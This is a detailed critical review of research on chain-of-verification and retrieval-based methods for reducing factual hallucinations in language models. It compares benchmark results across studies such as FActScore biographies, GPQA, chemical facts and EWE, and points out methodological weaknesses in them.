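Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B Chat, a newer, instruction-tuned Meta model, without worked examples. It did worse than the Llama 65B drafts on all four tests, scoring 0.12 precision on Wikidata, 0.05 precision on Wiki-Category, 0.20 F1 on MultiSpanQA and a FActScore of 41.3. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered every score slightly. The researchers concluded that neither instruction tuning nor step-by-step reasoning reduces hallucinations.

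The comparison is too uneven to support this conclusion. Llama 65B was given examples showing the kind and length of answer the test expected, while Llama 2 Chat got no examples. Llama 2 Chat often added extra text, so the researchers told it to list only the answers and then used a separate program to pick out the names. On MultiSpanQA, it gave about as many of the expected answers as the Llama 65B drafts did (recall of 0.40 versus 0.38), but its precision was only 0.13 because it also gave many more wrong or irrelevant answers.

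Step-by-step reasoning shows the same pattern on Wikidata. It produced 0.75 correct names per question, more than any other method, but also 8.92 wrong ones. Some of the wrong names may be ones that the model mentioned in its reasoning and the name-finding program counted as answers.

Giving both models the same examples would have made the test of instruction tuning fairer. The researchers also never ran CoVe on Llama 2 Chat, so their results cannot show whether the method helps the kind of model most people use.

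### ChatGPT, PerplexityAI and the effect of length

For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues took the automatic scores of three commercial systems from Min and colleagues. Factor+revise scored higher than all three. In the table below, the counts of supported claims are again the product of the previous two columns.

| System | Claims | FActScore | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B with factor+revise | 12.3 | 71.4 | 8.8 |
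| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 41.1 | 10.8 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.7 | 20.4 |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 61.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 64.9 | 41.3 | 26.8 |

Llama 65B with CoVe was more precise than ChatGPT, but its biographies contained fewer than half as many supported facts. They were also shorter than the human-written biographies that Min and colleagues collected for a different set of people, which averaged 29 claims.

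Short biographies have an advantage on this measure because the early sentences tend to contain the safest facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested for this by cutting Llama 2 Chat's answers to ten sentences, which raised its score only from 41.3 to 42.7, and they concluded that length matters little. But ChatGPT's biographies had about 4.4 claims per sentence, and at that rate ten sentences hold about 44 claims, more than three times as many as a CoVe biography. Cutting the answers to three sentences would have been a closer match. Cutting the answers of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, the systems that CoVe was reported to have beaten, would also have been more informative.

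Refusals bias the comparison the other way. FActScore leaves out prompts that a system declines to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of prompts and PerplexityAI declined 9%. If these systems tended to decline when they knew little about the person, their scores exclude some of the hardest cases. Dhuliawala and colleagues report no refusals for Llama 65B. The worked examples contained only complete biographies, so it probably attempted a biography for nearly everyone.

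The comparison showing CoVe ahead of PerplexityAI is the weakest of these. Factor+revise led by 9.8 points on the automatic score, but PerplexityAI's automatic score was 9.9 points below its human score. Factor+revise's automatic score of 71.4 can't be compared directly with PerplexityAI's human score of 71.5, because human raters might also have scored Llama 65B differently from the automatic judge. But the published lead is no larger than the judge's known error on one of the two systems, so the tests do not show which was more precise.

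PerplexityAI also lost points for irrelevant claims, which FActScore counts as failures. Human raters marked about 16% of its claims as irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Wikipedia supported about 85% of the claims they considered relevant.

### Rare people

Dhuliawala and colleagues also split the biography scores by how rare the facts were. CoVe improved on the draft for both rare and common facts. It scored higher than PerplexityAI on the more common facts, but PerplexityAI did better on the very rare ones, where the researchers consider retrieval essential. Because the judge underrated PerplexityAI overall, the published scores may understate PerplexityAI's lead on rare facts and overstate CoVe's lead on common ones.

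Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which uses retrieval, also did worse on rare people. Human raters judged it half as precise on the rarest people as on the most common.

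## Independent tests of chain-of-verification and newer models

All of Meta's reported gains come from tests that the method's developers ran on one model, Llama 65B. To replicate them, researchers would need to give a model the same list questions or biography prompts, score the answers the same way, and check whether CoVe still helps. Three outside groups have since tested CoVe on newer models, but on different tasks: reasoning and coding problems, chemical facts, and creative programming and storytelling. Their results are evidence of how well CoVe works on other tasks and newer models, but they neither confirm nor overturn Meta's figures for lists and biographies.

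### The dispute over self-correction

CoVe appeared during a debate over whether language models can correct their own work. Several papers from 2023 reported that models improved when prompted to criticize and revise their answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, trace this optimism to an idea from computer science, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, it can take a long search to colour the points of a network with a few colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

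Stechly and colleagues doubt that this idea applies to language models. If a model answers by retrieving something close to its training text, how hard a problem is for an ordinary algorithm should matter little, and checking may be no easier for the model than solving.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models a second attempt at school mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that combine several facts. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse than on their first attempt.

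Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 in longer loops of up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged and criticized it in response to a separate prompt, and then used the criticism in its next attempt. The tasks were network colouring, planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. On almost all of these tasks, the loop made the results worse, and more rounds made them worse still. GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions.

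They then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a program that always judges correctly, and performance rose substantially. Most of that gain remained when they dropped the criticism and asked GPT-4 the same question until the program accepted an answer, so most of the improvement came from the reliable judge rather than the feedback.

This was not a test of CoVe, because the judging prompt contained the whole solution, while CoVe's better versions hide the draft and ask about single facts. In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues described self-correction as having a generally poor record but made an exception for CoVe's list questions.

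### CoVe on reasoning, mathematics and code

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, 2025) compared CoVe with several other correction methods on nine models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3. They drew about 100 questions from each of seven published test sets. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the nine models for a plain prompt, a prompt to think step by step, and CoVe.

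| Test set | Content | Plain | Step by step | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 18.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 86.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 61.2 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 75.1 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
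| HumanEval | Short computer programs | 72.7 | 60.1 | 77.0 |

CoVe beat the plain prompt on every set except CommonsenseQA, and it matched or beat the step-by-step prompt on all of them. This appears to contradict Huang and colleagues, who also tested on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, but the averages leave out a lot of detail.

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain from CoVe came from QwQ-32B, which rose by 30 points, and GPT-3.5, which rose by 16. The other seven models gained less than one point on average. On CommonsenseQA, CoVe raised the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude by 8 to 12 points. It left one of the six open models unchanged and lowered the scores of the other five, by as much as 16 points for the smaller Qwen2.5.

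The largest gain was on GPQA, and it is also the hardest to interpret. In its published form each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%, yet the plain prompt averaged 18.6% and the smaller Qwen2.5 scored 7.5%. The scoring may have missed many of the plain answers, perhaps because the model didn't put its final choice in the required format. In that case, any method that asks for a final answer a second time would score higher, even if the checks gave the model no useful information. Two different methods, Self-Refine and the search-based RARR, gained about as much as CoVe did on GPQA, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

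The step-by-step prompt is also a weak baseline here, scoring below the plain prompt on five of the seven sets and losing more than 12 points on code. Self-Refine, in which the model comments on its own visible answer and then rewrites it, beat CoVe on four of the six sets where Tie and colleagues tried both. The comparison is rough because they gave worked examples to Self-Refine but not to CoVe. Still, it gives no evidence that CoVe's distinctive part, the separate verification questions, is what helps on this kind of task.

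It is also unclear which version of CoVe they ran. Their published instructions tell the model to answer each verification question "independently" and ignore its previous responses, which would matter only if it could still see them. Their cost table lists one model call per question for CoVe, which would also leave the draft in view. But in the one example they print, the model seems to have answered without seeing even the original problem.

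That example also shows how poorly CoVe fits mathematics. Emily has a five-dollar bill, a cake costs 6 euros, and the question is how much her friend Berengere must add if a euro is worth $1.25. The draft correctly answered 2 euros. One verification question then asked whether the cake's price was confirmed to be 6 euros, and the model replied that it could not tell without the source. The final answer stayed correct, but this check did not contribute to it. The problem gives the price, so there is no outside fact to recall, and a useful check would have repeated the division and the subtraction.

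HotpotQA is the closest of the seven sets to what Meta tested, because its questions are factual ones about people, places and works. CoVe scored 2.3 points higher than the plain prompt on HotpotQA and the same as step-by-step thinking. Even HotpotQA requires only one short answer per question, so it cannot show whether CoVe removes false claims from a longer text.

Tie and colleagues reported no error bars with their main results, and with about 100 questions per set, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. They also report CoVe's gain on GPQA as 23.24 points in the text but 18.85 in the table.

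### Corrections that cancel out

A checking step can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, and an average score doesn't separate the two effects. Tie and colleagues measured both for CoVe with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the sets.

Suppose a model gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and CoVe fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by *e* × *f* − (1 − *e*) × *b*. This is zero when *e* equals *b* / (*f* + *b*), and below that error rate CoVe lowers accuracy. The table applies the formula to their figures, in percent except for the last row, which is in percentage points.

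| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA | AQuA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the plain prompt | 67.7 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Wrong answers that CoVe fixed | 31.6 | 36.0 | 52.1 |
| Right answers that CoVe broke | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Error rate at which the two cancel out | 20.4 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Measured change in accuracy | +10.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 |

On HotpotQA, CoVe fixed more than half of Claude's wrong answers and broke only one right answer in 15. That sounds like a good trade, but Claude had between seven and eight right answers for every wrong one, so the two effects almost exactly cancelled. The same happened on AQuA. On GPQA, where Claude was usually wrong, there was much more to fix. (The formula predicts a gain of about 19 points there, well above the measured 10.9, so the two sets of results do not fully agree.)

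By this arithmetic, a check with the same *f* and *b* does less good as newer models make fewer mistakes, and eventually does harm. CoVe can stay useful only if its checks improve along with the drafts.

### Models trained to reason

Some recent models receive extra training, usually reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they often check their work as they reason. Tie and colleagues conclude that, because of this checking, such models gain only marginally from correction methods. For CoVe, this conclusion is based on two models.

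DeepSeek-V3 with CoVe gained 20.8 points on GPQA and 5.9 on AQuA. It stayed within a point of its plain score on HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and lost 12.3 points on MATH and 9.1 on code. Excluding GPQA, whose baseline is doubtful, CoVe lowered its score by 2.7 points on average. This roughly matches the cancelling effect expected for a strong model. But DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model. Tie and colleagues class it as a reasoning model because its developers gave it some of the behavior of DeepSeek-R1, a dedicated reasoning model.

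QwQ-32B, a dedicated reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, gained 30 points on GSM8K and 37 on code, but lost 8 on MATH and 10 on CommonsenseQA. The plain-prompt scores behind these gains look wrong. QwQ-32B solved 19.9% of the programming tasks with the plain prompt, while Llama 3.1, with a quarter as many parameters, solved 73.4%. Tie and colleagues attribute QwQ's uneven results to its small size, but that cannot explain why a smaller model did so much better. More likely, the scoring program could not read many of QwQ's answers, perhaps because its long reasoning ran out of space before the final line.

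The study reports individual results for its other dedicated reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, only with the plain prompt. Its conclusion nonetheless says that R1 improved consistently through repeated refinement.

Built-in checking might not replace CoVe on factual questions. A reasoning model reviews its draft in the same context in which it wrote it, so it can copy its own mistake, as Llama 65B tended to do in the joint version of CoVe. Hiding the draft could therefore still help. The study cannot settle this, because it is unclear whether the draft was hidden and most of the questions test reasoning more than recall.

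### Chemical facts and models from 2026

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly with much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They ran CoVe on questions about molecular formulas (the atoms in a molecule), formation energies (the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (the symmetry of a crystal). Each model answered every question three times, for 4,427 runs in total.

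CoVe used four calls per question, for a draft, a plan, one set of independent answers and a revision. This matches Meta's two-step version, which hides the draft while the model answers all the verification questions together. Polat and colleagues checked the results against scientific databases and calculated the share of wrong values among the answers that stated a value. The last column gives this error rate when a program checks the answer against a database and gives the model the correct value.

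| Fact | Plain prompt | CoVe | Correction from a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% | 4% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% | 24% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% | No significant change |

The researchers judged that CoVe improved none of the three. Their formation-energy figure for CoVe includes a correction, because about a quarter of the CoVe answers used a typographic minus sign that the scoring program could not read, which made correct values look wrong. With the correction, the error was 29.5%, 1.8 points below the plain prompt. They did not make the same correction to their published result for simple self-criticism, which appeared to raise formation-energy error from 31% to 38%, so some of that increase may also be a scoring problem.

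"No improvement" slightly understates the result for molecular formulas, where error fell by 2.9 points. With about 450 formulas in the baseline, a gap of that size could easily be chance. If the drop is real and CoVe did not make any correct formulas wrong, it fixed about one wrong formula in eight, compared with about four in five for correction from the database.

Polat and colleagues argue that CoVe did so little because a model cannot supply a fact it never learned, however carefully it checks its answers. The baseline errors fit this explanation, since the models made no mistakes on the formulas of the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong for recently recorded ones, such as the HIV drug lenacapavir.

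Repeated sampling supports the diagnosis. The researchers had the models answer each question eight times and treated disagreement among the answers as a warning. For the rarer compounds, this caught 86% of the wrong formulas, so asking again was a fair way to detect that the models were unsure. But the other answers were mostly wrong too, and comparing them did not show which formula was right.

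Another experiment measured error detection and correction separately. On formation energies, the database program detected only 19% of the wrong values. Adding the disagreement warning raised this share to about 94%, but overall error stayed flat or rose slightly. The warning also flagged most of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, and only 46% of the answers that the models rewrote after a warning were correct.

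Polat and colleagues express this with a formula similar to the one for cancelled corrections, but they split the fixing rate in two. The error rate after correction is *e* × (1 − *d* × *r*), plus the share of answers that the process changes from right to wrong. Here *e* is the initial error rate, *d* is the chance of noticing a wrong answer, and *r* is the chance of repairing it once noticed. For molecular formulas with the database, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97, so an initial error rate of 22% should fall to about 4.5%, close to the 4% they observed. Without a database, *r* is the chance that the model finds the right value unaided, which is near zero for a formula it never learned.

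With the database, the models adopted the correct value 80% to 97% of the time, regardless of the kind of fact. The researchers call detection the bottleneck because the results were limited by how many errors the program detected, whereas CoVe is limited by both detection and repair.

Polat and colleagues report CoVe's results only for the four models together, so the average could hide a modest benefit for the weaker ones. Before any correction, GPT-5.5 got 1% of formulas wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 10%, DeepSeek v4 Pro 20% and Qwen3-235B 46%, so a correction method had far more errors to fix in Qwen3 than in GPT-5.5.

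### Creativity as a side effect

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, asked whether methods that reduce hallucination also make a model less inventive. They expected this because an unusual connection between ideas can look like an error. They ran CoVe on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and on 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models.

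One test used 199 competitive programming problems with up to five added restrictions on the techniques allowed. The researchers measured novelty as the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. In the other test, the model wrote stories to meet a growing list of requirements, and the researchers measured variety as the share of short word sequences that the story does not repeat.

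CoVe raised these scores in most models. In programming, the smallest Llama gained up to 12.5% over its baseline, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the Qwen model gained 2% to 4%, and Mistral ranged from 3% below its baseline to 2% above. In the stories, the two smaller Llama models gained 5% to 8% and Mistral about 2%. CoVe had little effect on whether the programs worked within the restrictions or the stories met their requirements. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives, but they did not test that explanation.

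The novelty score does not require the program to work, so a broken program that uses an odd technique counts as more inventive than a correct one that uses a common technique. The story measure tends to favour shorter texts, which have less room for repetition, so a change in length could change the score without any change in imagination.

The study did not score factual accuracy, so it does not show whether CoVe reduced hallucinations in these models. It does weaken one possible objection to the method, that checking facts makes a model's writing duller. Programs and stories contain few facts to look up, so the verification questions probably served a different purpose from the one Meta designed them for.

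### Where lists and biographies fall

Kamoi and colleagues made their exception for answers whose parts are easier to check than to produce, which includes lists but not biographies. Biographies are like the chemistry test in this respect. In that test, a verification question about ampicillin's formula repeats the original question. CoVe barely helped with the chemical facts, but it clearly improved Llama 65B's biographies.

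The most likely explanation is that a biography can improve by getting shorter. If the model gives one birth date in its draft and another when asked separately, it can leave the date out without knowing which is right, or whether either is. The disagreement among the chemistry samples suggests that current models still give inconsistent answers about facts they don't know. But when a question asks for a single formula, a model that leaves it out has not answered. Under Polat and colleagues' measure, a model would have scored better by withholding the values it was unsure of, but error still barely changed.

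Meta's MultiSpanQA result complicates this account. In that test, CoVe added correct answers about simple facts that Llama 65B often knew but left out of its first attempt. A model is less likely to know the formulas of the rare compounds that caused most of the formula errors. Whether the model knows the fact therefore seems to matter at least as much as the form of the answer.

It is hard to predict from this how CoVe would do on biographies by a current model. Suppose the model writes 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and CoVe removes half of the unsupported claims and 5% of the supported ones, as its best version did for Llama 65B. Precision would rise from 90% to about 95%, but CoVe would delete about two supported claims along with the two unsupported ones.

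A newer model should also answer the verification questions more accurately, so verification would remove fewer true claims. But the errors left in its drafts may be the ones it makes most consistently, and a separate question would not expose those. Repeating the original biography test on a current model and counting the supported claims before and after verification would show which effect is larger.

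## Checking drafts against outside text

CoVe does little to correct false facts the model has learned, and Dhuliawala and colleagues called retrieval an "obvious extension" of the method. Other researchers, some of them also at FAIR, have since tried answering the verification questions from retrieved documents.

### Answering from documents instead of memory

Only the third step of CoVe has to change. A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how closely they match a query, receives the verification question and returns a few passages. The model then answers the question with those passages in its prompt.

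A model may wrongly learn in training that the bird of paradise, a houseplant, prefers dry air, and repeat this in a draft. If CoVe prompts the model separately for the plant's preferred humidity, it will probably answer "low", and the error will remain. If a search instead finds a page that gives the preferred humidity as 60% to 70%, the model can correct the draft. The page may use the botanical name, *Strelitzia*, so the model also has to know that this is the same plant.

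*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes EWE, a system that checks each part of an answer while the model is still writing. The FAIR paper was published at the ACL conference in July 2025.

### Explicit working memory, step by step

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation searches once, places the passages before the prompt and lets the model write the whole answer. EWE keeps searching:

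1. Before the model writes anything, the system searches with the user's question and fills a memory with the passages it finds. The memory has a fixed number of units, each holding the same amount of text.
2. When the model has finished a new sentence, it pauses. The system searches C4, a large collection of web pages, and Wikipedia, using the question and the new sentence together as the query. Passages above a relevance threshold enter the memory and push out the oldest ones.
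3. Less often, a fact-checker also examines the sentence. It uses VeriScore's own models to extract the claims and judge each one against Google results. If any claim lacks support, the search text that bears on it enters the memory. For the plant, this would be the passage about 60% to 70% humidity.
4. The system deletes the faulty sentence, goes back to where it began and has the model write it again with the new memory. A sentence that passes stays, and the model continues.

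In the main experiments, the system paused to search at every step and to fact-check at every eighth step, skipping a pause if there was no new sentence.

The memory does not hold passages as text in the prompt. The model processes each unit separately and stores the intermediate results, so the system can replace one unit without processing the others, or the answer so far, again. At each layer of the network, the model combines each of the *k* units with the prompt and the answer so far, which gives *k* output vectors *h*ᵢ. It computes one more from the prompt and answer alone, and averages them all:

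*h* = Σ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ *α*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to *k* + 1

The model's attention calculation gives each unit a weight *α*ᵢ, which is larger when the unit's text matches the current position more strongly. A relevant passage therefore influences the next word more than an irrelevant one.

In CoVe, the model finishes its draft before checking anything, whereas EWE removes false sentences before the model can build on them. Removing them early should limit the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described, but Chen, Li and colleagues did not measure that effect separately.

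### Gains on long answers

The tests used 813 prompts from four sets: LongFact (questions about specific objects and concepts), Fava (information requests from several sources), AlpacaFact (factual requests from real users) and 181 of Min and colleagues' biography prompts. Every prompt also asked for as many specific details as possible. The table gives VeriScore F1, in points out of 100, for Llama 3.1 70B.

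| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| CoVe | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| CoVe with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| One search before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| EWE | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

EWE beat the plain model by 3.1 to 12.6 points. Chen, Li and colleagues describe this gain as 2 to 6 points, which doesn't match their own results and is closer to EWE's lead over a single search, 0.9 to 5.9 points. A single search gave between half and three-quarters of the total gain on each set, and repeated searching and checking gave the rest. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, EWE's lead over a single search shrank to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The researchers suspect that a small model uses the feedback less well.

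The scores are also circular, because EWE uses VeriScore's models to correct its sentences and VeriScore then grades the result. Any mistake the checker makes consistently would raise EWE's score without making its answers more accurate.

To test this, Chen, Li and colleagues asked six people to judge sentences from EWE and from the single-search system. They measured how well these judgements agreed with VeriScore using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for EWE and 0.61 for the single-search system, so VeriScore was not noticeably less reliable on EWE's text. But the study had only 95 usable judgements. The researchers also chose sentences so that each level of error was equally represented, so the results cannot show whether people would find EWE's answers more accurate overall.

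GPT-4o judged helpfulness by comparing each answer with the plain 70B model's answer to the same prompt. EWE's win rate was between 49.9% and 50.2% on all four sets, so the judge rated its answers about as good as the plain ones. The single search won 37% to 49% of comparisons, and CoVe won 31% to 39%. The judge tended to choose the plain answers over the more accurate ones, which suggests it gave little weight to factual errors.

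### Chain-of-verification on a newer model

This study also nearly repeats Meta's 2023 biography test on a newer model, using biographies of almost the same people and the same version of CoVe, factor+revise. F1 rose by only 0.6 points on biographies and fell on the other three sets.

Chen, Li and colleagues explain that CoVe's answers were precise but short, which lowered recall. The 2023 results would look similar under VeriScore, whose target for biographies was 43 supported claims. Llama 65B's drafts had about 9.3 supported claims and a precision of 0.56, for an F1 of 0.31. Factor+revise had 8.8 supported claims and a precision of 0.71, for an F1 of 0.32. The comparison is rough because the two measures split text into claims differently, but the large gain in 2023 and the tiny one here may reflect much the same behaviour.

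Answering the verification questions from retrieved passages raised CoVe's scores on every set, but they stayed 2.0 to 5.6 points below those from a single search before writing. The single search probably did better because it helps the model find things to write about, whereas CoVe can use its passages only for claims already in the draft. CoVe lowered the smaller Llama's F1 by 4 to 19 points, and the score stayed below the plain model's on three of the four sets even with retrieval.

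The researchers adapted a public implementation of CoVe. Part of the deficit could come from its prompts, which may suit Llama 3.1 less well than Meta's worked examples suited Llama 65B.

### Which settings mattered, and the cost

Chen, Li and colleagues tested different EWE settings on only 50 LongFact prompts, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

Adding more memory units lowered precision, probably because old passages stayed in memory after the answer had changed topic. Shorter units raised precision and lowered recall. Raising the relevance threshold helped until it excluded too many passages and recall fell. More frequent fact-checking always improved the score. Checking only when the model's word probabilities suggested it was unsure could do better than checking at fixed intervals, with fewer checks.

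Feedback worked better as passages from the search than as a list of false claims with an instruction to avoid them. Models sometimes responded to that instruction by repeating a false claim and adding that it might not be accurate. F1 ranged from 72.2 to 74.8 across the forms of feedback tested, compared with 72.5 for a single search. Deleting faulty sentences and writing them again helped slightly even without any text from the fact-checker, so some of the gain comes from making a second attempt.

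The researchers published no timings. They state that EWE is not significantly slower than other methods that search repeatedly, but they do not compare it with a plain model or a single search. VeriScore runs a search for every claim, so fully checking a biography with 43 claims would take 43 searches and 43 verdicts, plus more for each sentence the model rewrites. Using search only in training, to compute rewards, avoids these extra steps for every later answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, estimates that checking a finished draft against documents roughly doubles the time to an answer.

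### List questions with documents supplied

*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (Scales, Schärli and Bousquet, 2025) measures how much a CoVe-style check adds when a model already has the relevant documents. Its questions come from QUEST, the dataset Dhuliawala and colleagues drew Wiki-Category from. Unlike Wiki-Category, QUEST-LOFT includes questions that combine several conditions, such as one asking for Swiss films about stalking.

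The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 questions, giving it the 40 best-matching documents for each one from a collection covering 328 Wikipedia subjects. In one setup the model listed only its answers. In another, it listed each candidate with the evidence for and against it, its reasoning and a verdict. In the verification step, the model then received each candidate in a separate prompt, with only the documents cited for it, and judged it again.

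| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Answers with evidence and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a separate check of each candidate | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| A separate check of every retrieved document, with no first answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Asking for evidence in the first answer added 0.14 to F1, and the verification step added 0.02. With 100 questions, a gain of 0.02 could be chance. When the model began both steps with free-form reasoning, verification lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.74. The researchers also wrote 28 simpler questions that don't require combining conditions, which makes them more like Wiki-Category. On those, verification changed F1 from 0.75 to 0.74.

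Recall rose in the main setup because the verifier also rechecked candidates that had been rejected in the first answer. The 2023 versions of CoVe for list tasks could remove wrong names but had no rejected names to restore.

Scales and colleagues also tested the verifier alone on 371 candidates, including wrong ones that models had proposed earlier. It judged 83% correctly, and 16% of the candidates it accepted were wrong, which the researchers consider one of the main limits on what verification can add.

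The researchers also checked the dataset's reference answers and their systems' proposed answers by hand, then scored every method against the corrected list. They estimate that the reference answer was wrong or debatable in a third or more of the errors in an earlier study. Wiki-Category came from the same dataset, so some of the names that Dhuliawala and colleagues counted as hallucinations may have been correct.

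### Chain-of-verification with retrieval in engineering

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Ashly Joseph of Cisco, appeared at an engineering conference in August 2025 and online in September 2026. Joseph's system retrieves engineering standards and design files, drafts an answer and writes a verification question for each claim. If its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It alerts the user to any claims it cannot verify.

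Joseph reports FActScores of 55.9 for CoVe alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination, a gain of 28% over CoVe alone. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues published the same three scores and the same 28% gain for Llama 65B's original draft, joint CoVe and factor+revise. They tested on biographies and used no retrieval. Three different systems tested on engineering questions would be very unlikely to match all three scores to the decimal place, and Joseph doesn't explain the match. The paper also lists a "LLaMA 2 65B" model, but Meta never released Llama 2 in that size. These scores should carry no weight until Joseph explains them or someone reproduces the experiment.

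In the paper's human evaluation, five mechanical engineers rated a sample of 100 answers for factual accuracy. CoVe averaged 3.8 out of 5, and CoVe with retrieval averaged 4.6. Joseph does not state how many questions the test contained or whether the engineers knew which system had written each answer. The engineers did not rate retrieval alone, so the ratings can't show whether verification adds anything to a search, the most important question here. At best, the ratings are weak evidence that documents improve CoVe, and the tests on Llama 3.1 are stronger evidence.

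### What search leaves unsolved

A check against documents can correct only what the retriever finds, as *SoK* notes. QUEST-LOFT made retrieval easy, since the top 40 documents contained 99% of the right answers. Scales and colleagues cite a specialized retriever whose top 100 results from the full QUEST collection of 325,505 pages contained only about 31% of the right answers. Adding sources does not always help. In EWE, using C4 and Wikipedia together beat either one alone on LongFact and biographies, but on AlpacaFact it scored 2.2 points below Wikipedia alone.

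Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also point out in *HalluHard* that a checker limited to search snippets can reject a true claim because the supporting passage lies deeper in the page, perhaps in a table or footnote. EWE uses such a checker and treats an inconclusive search as a failure, so it may delete true but obscure sentences.

A model can also find the right source and misread it. Fan and colleagues tested this with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, in which models had to cite sources for their claims. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims, compared with about 60% without search. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but claimed that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.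 *SoK* describes a related failure, in which a system attaches an irrelevant source to a claim because the required format includes a citation.

Fan and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. The 30% figure applies to deliberately hard questions. On SimpleQA, an easier test, GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1% of questions correctly.

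Subjects that few people have written about remain difficult to check. Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and they cite earlier work that found more hallucinations about subjects without a Wikipedia page. The model's training data contains little about such subjects, and a search is likely to return little more, so the retriever and the model's memory tend to fail together. An unsupported claim may therefore be false, or it may simply be undocumented online.

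## Preference training on the model's own answers

Developers can check a large batch of answers once and train the model on the results, instead of searching for every answer. The trained model then answers from memory at its normal speed.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this on Meta's Llama 2. Lin did the work as an intern at Meta, with colleagues there and at two universities. They had noticed that Llama 2 made more false claims after the usual fine-tuning and preference training.

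### A pilot on biographies

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more accurate when it learns from more accurate examples. They used the pretrained Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the family. With five worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, then ten more of each with Wikipedia passages added to the prompt.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the biographies from memory and another on the retrieval-based ones. They then trained further with DPO on two kinds of preference pair. In one, both biographies came from the model's memory, and the one with the higher FActScore counted as better. In the other, a retrieval-based biography always counted as better than one from memory. The table gives the results and the average number of claims per biography for Min and colleagues' 183 people.

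| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both biographies from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based preferred to memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

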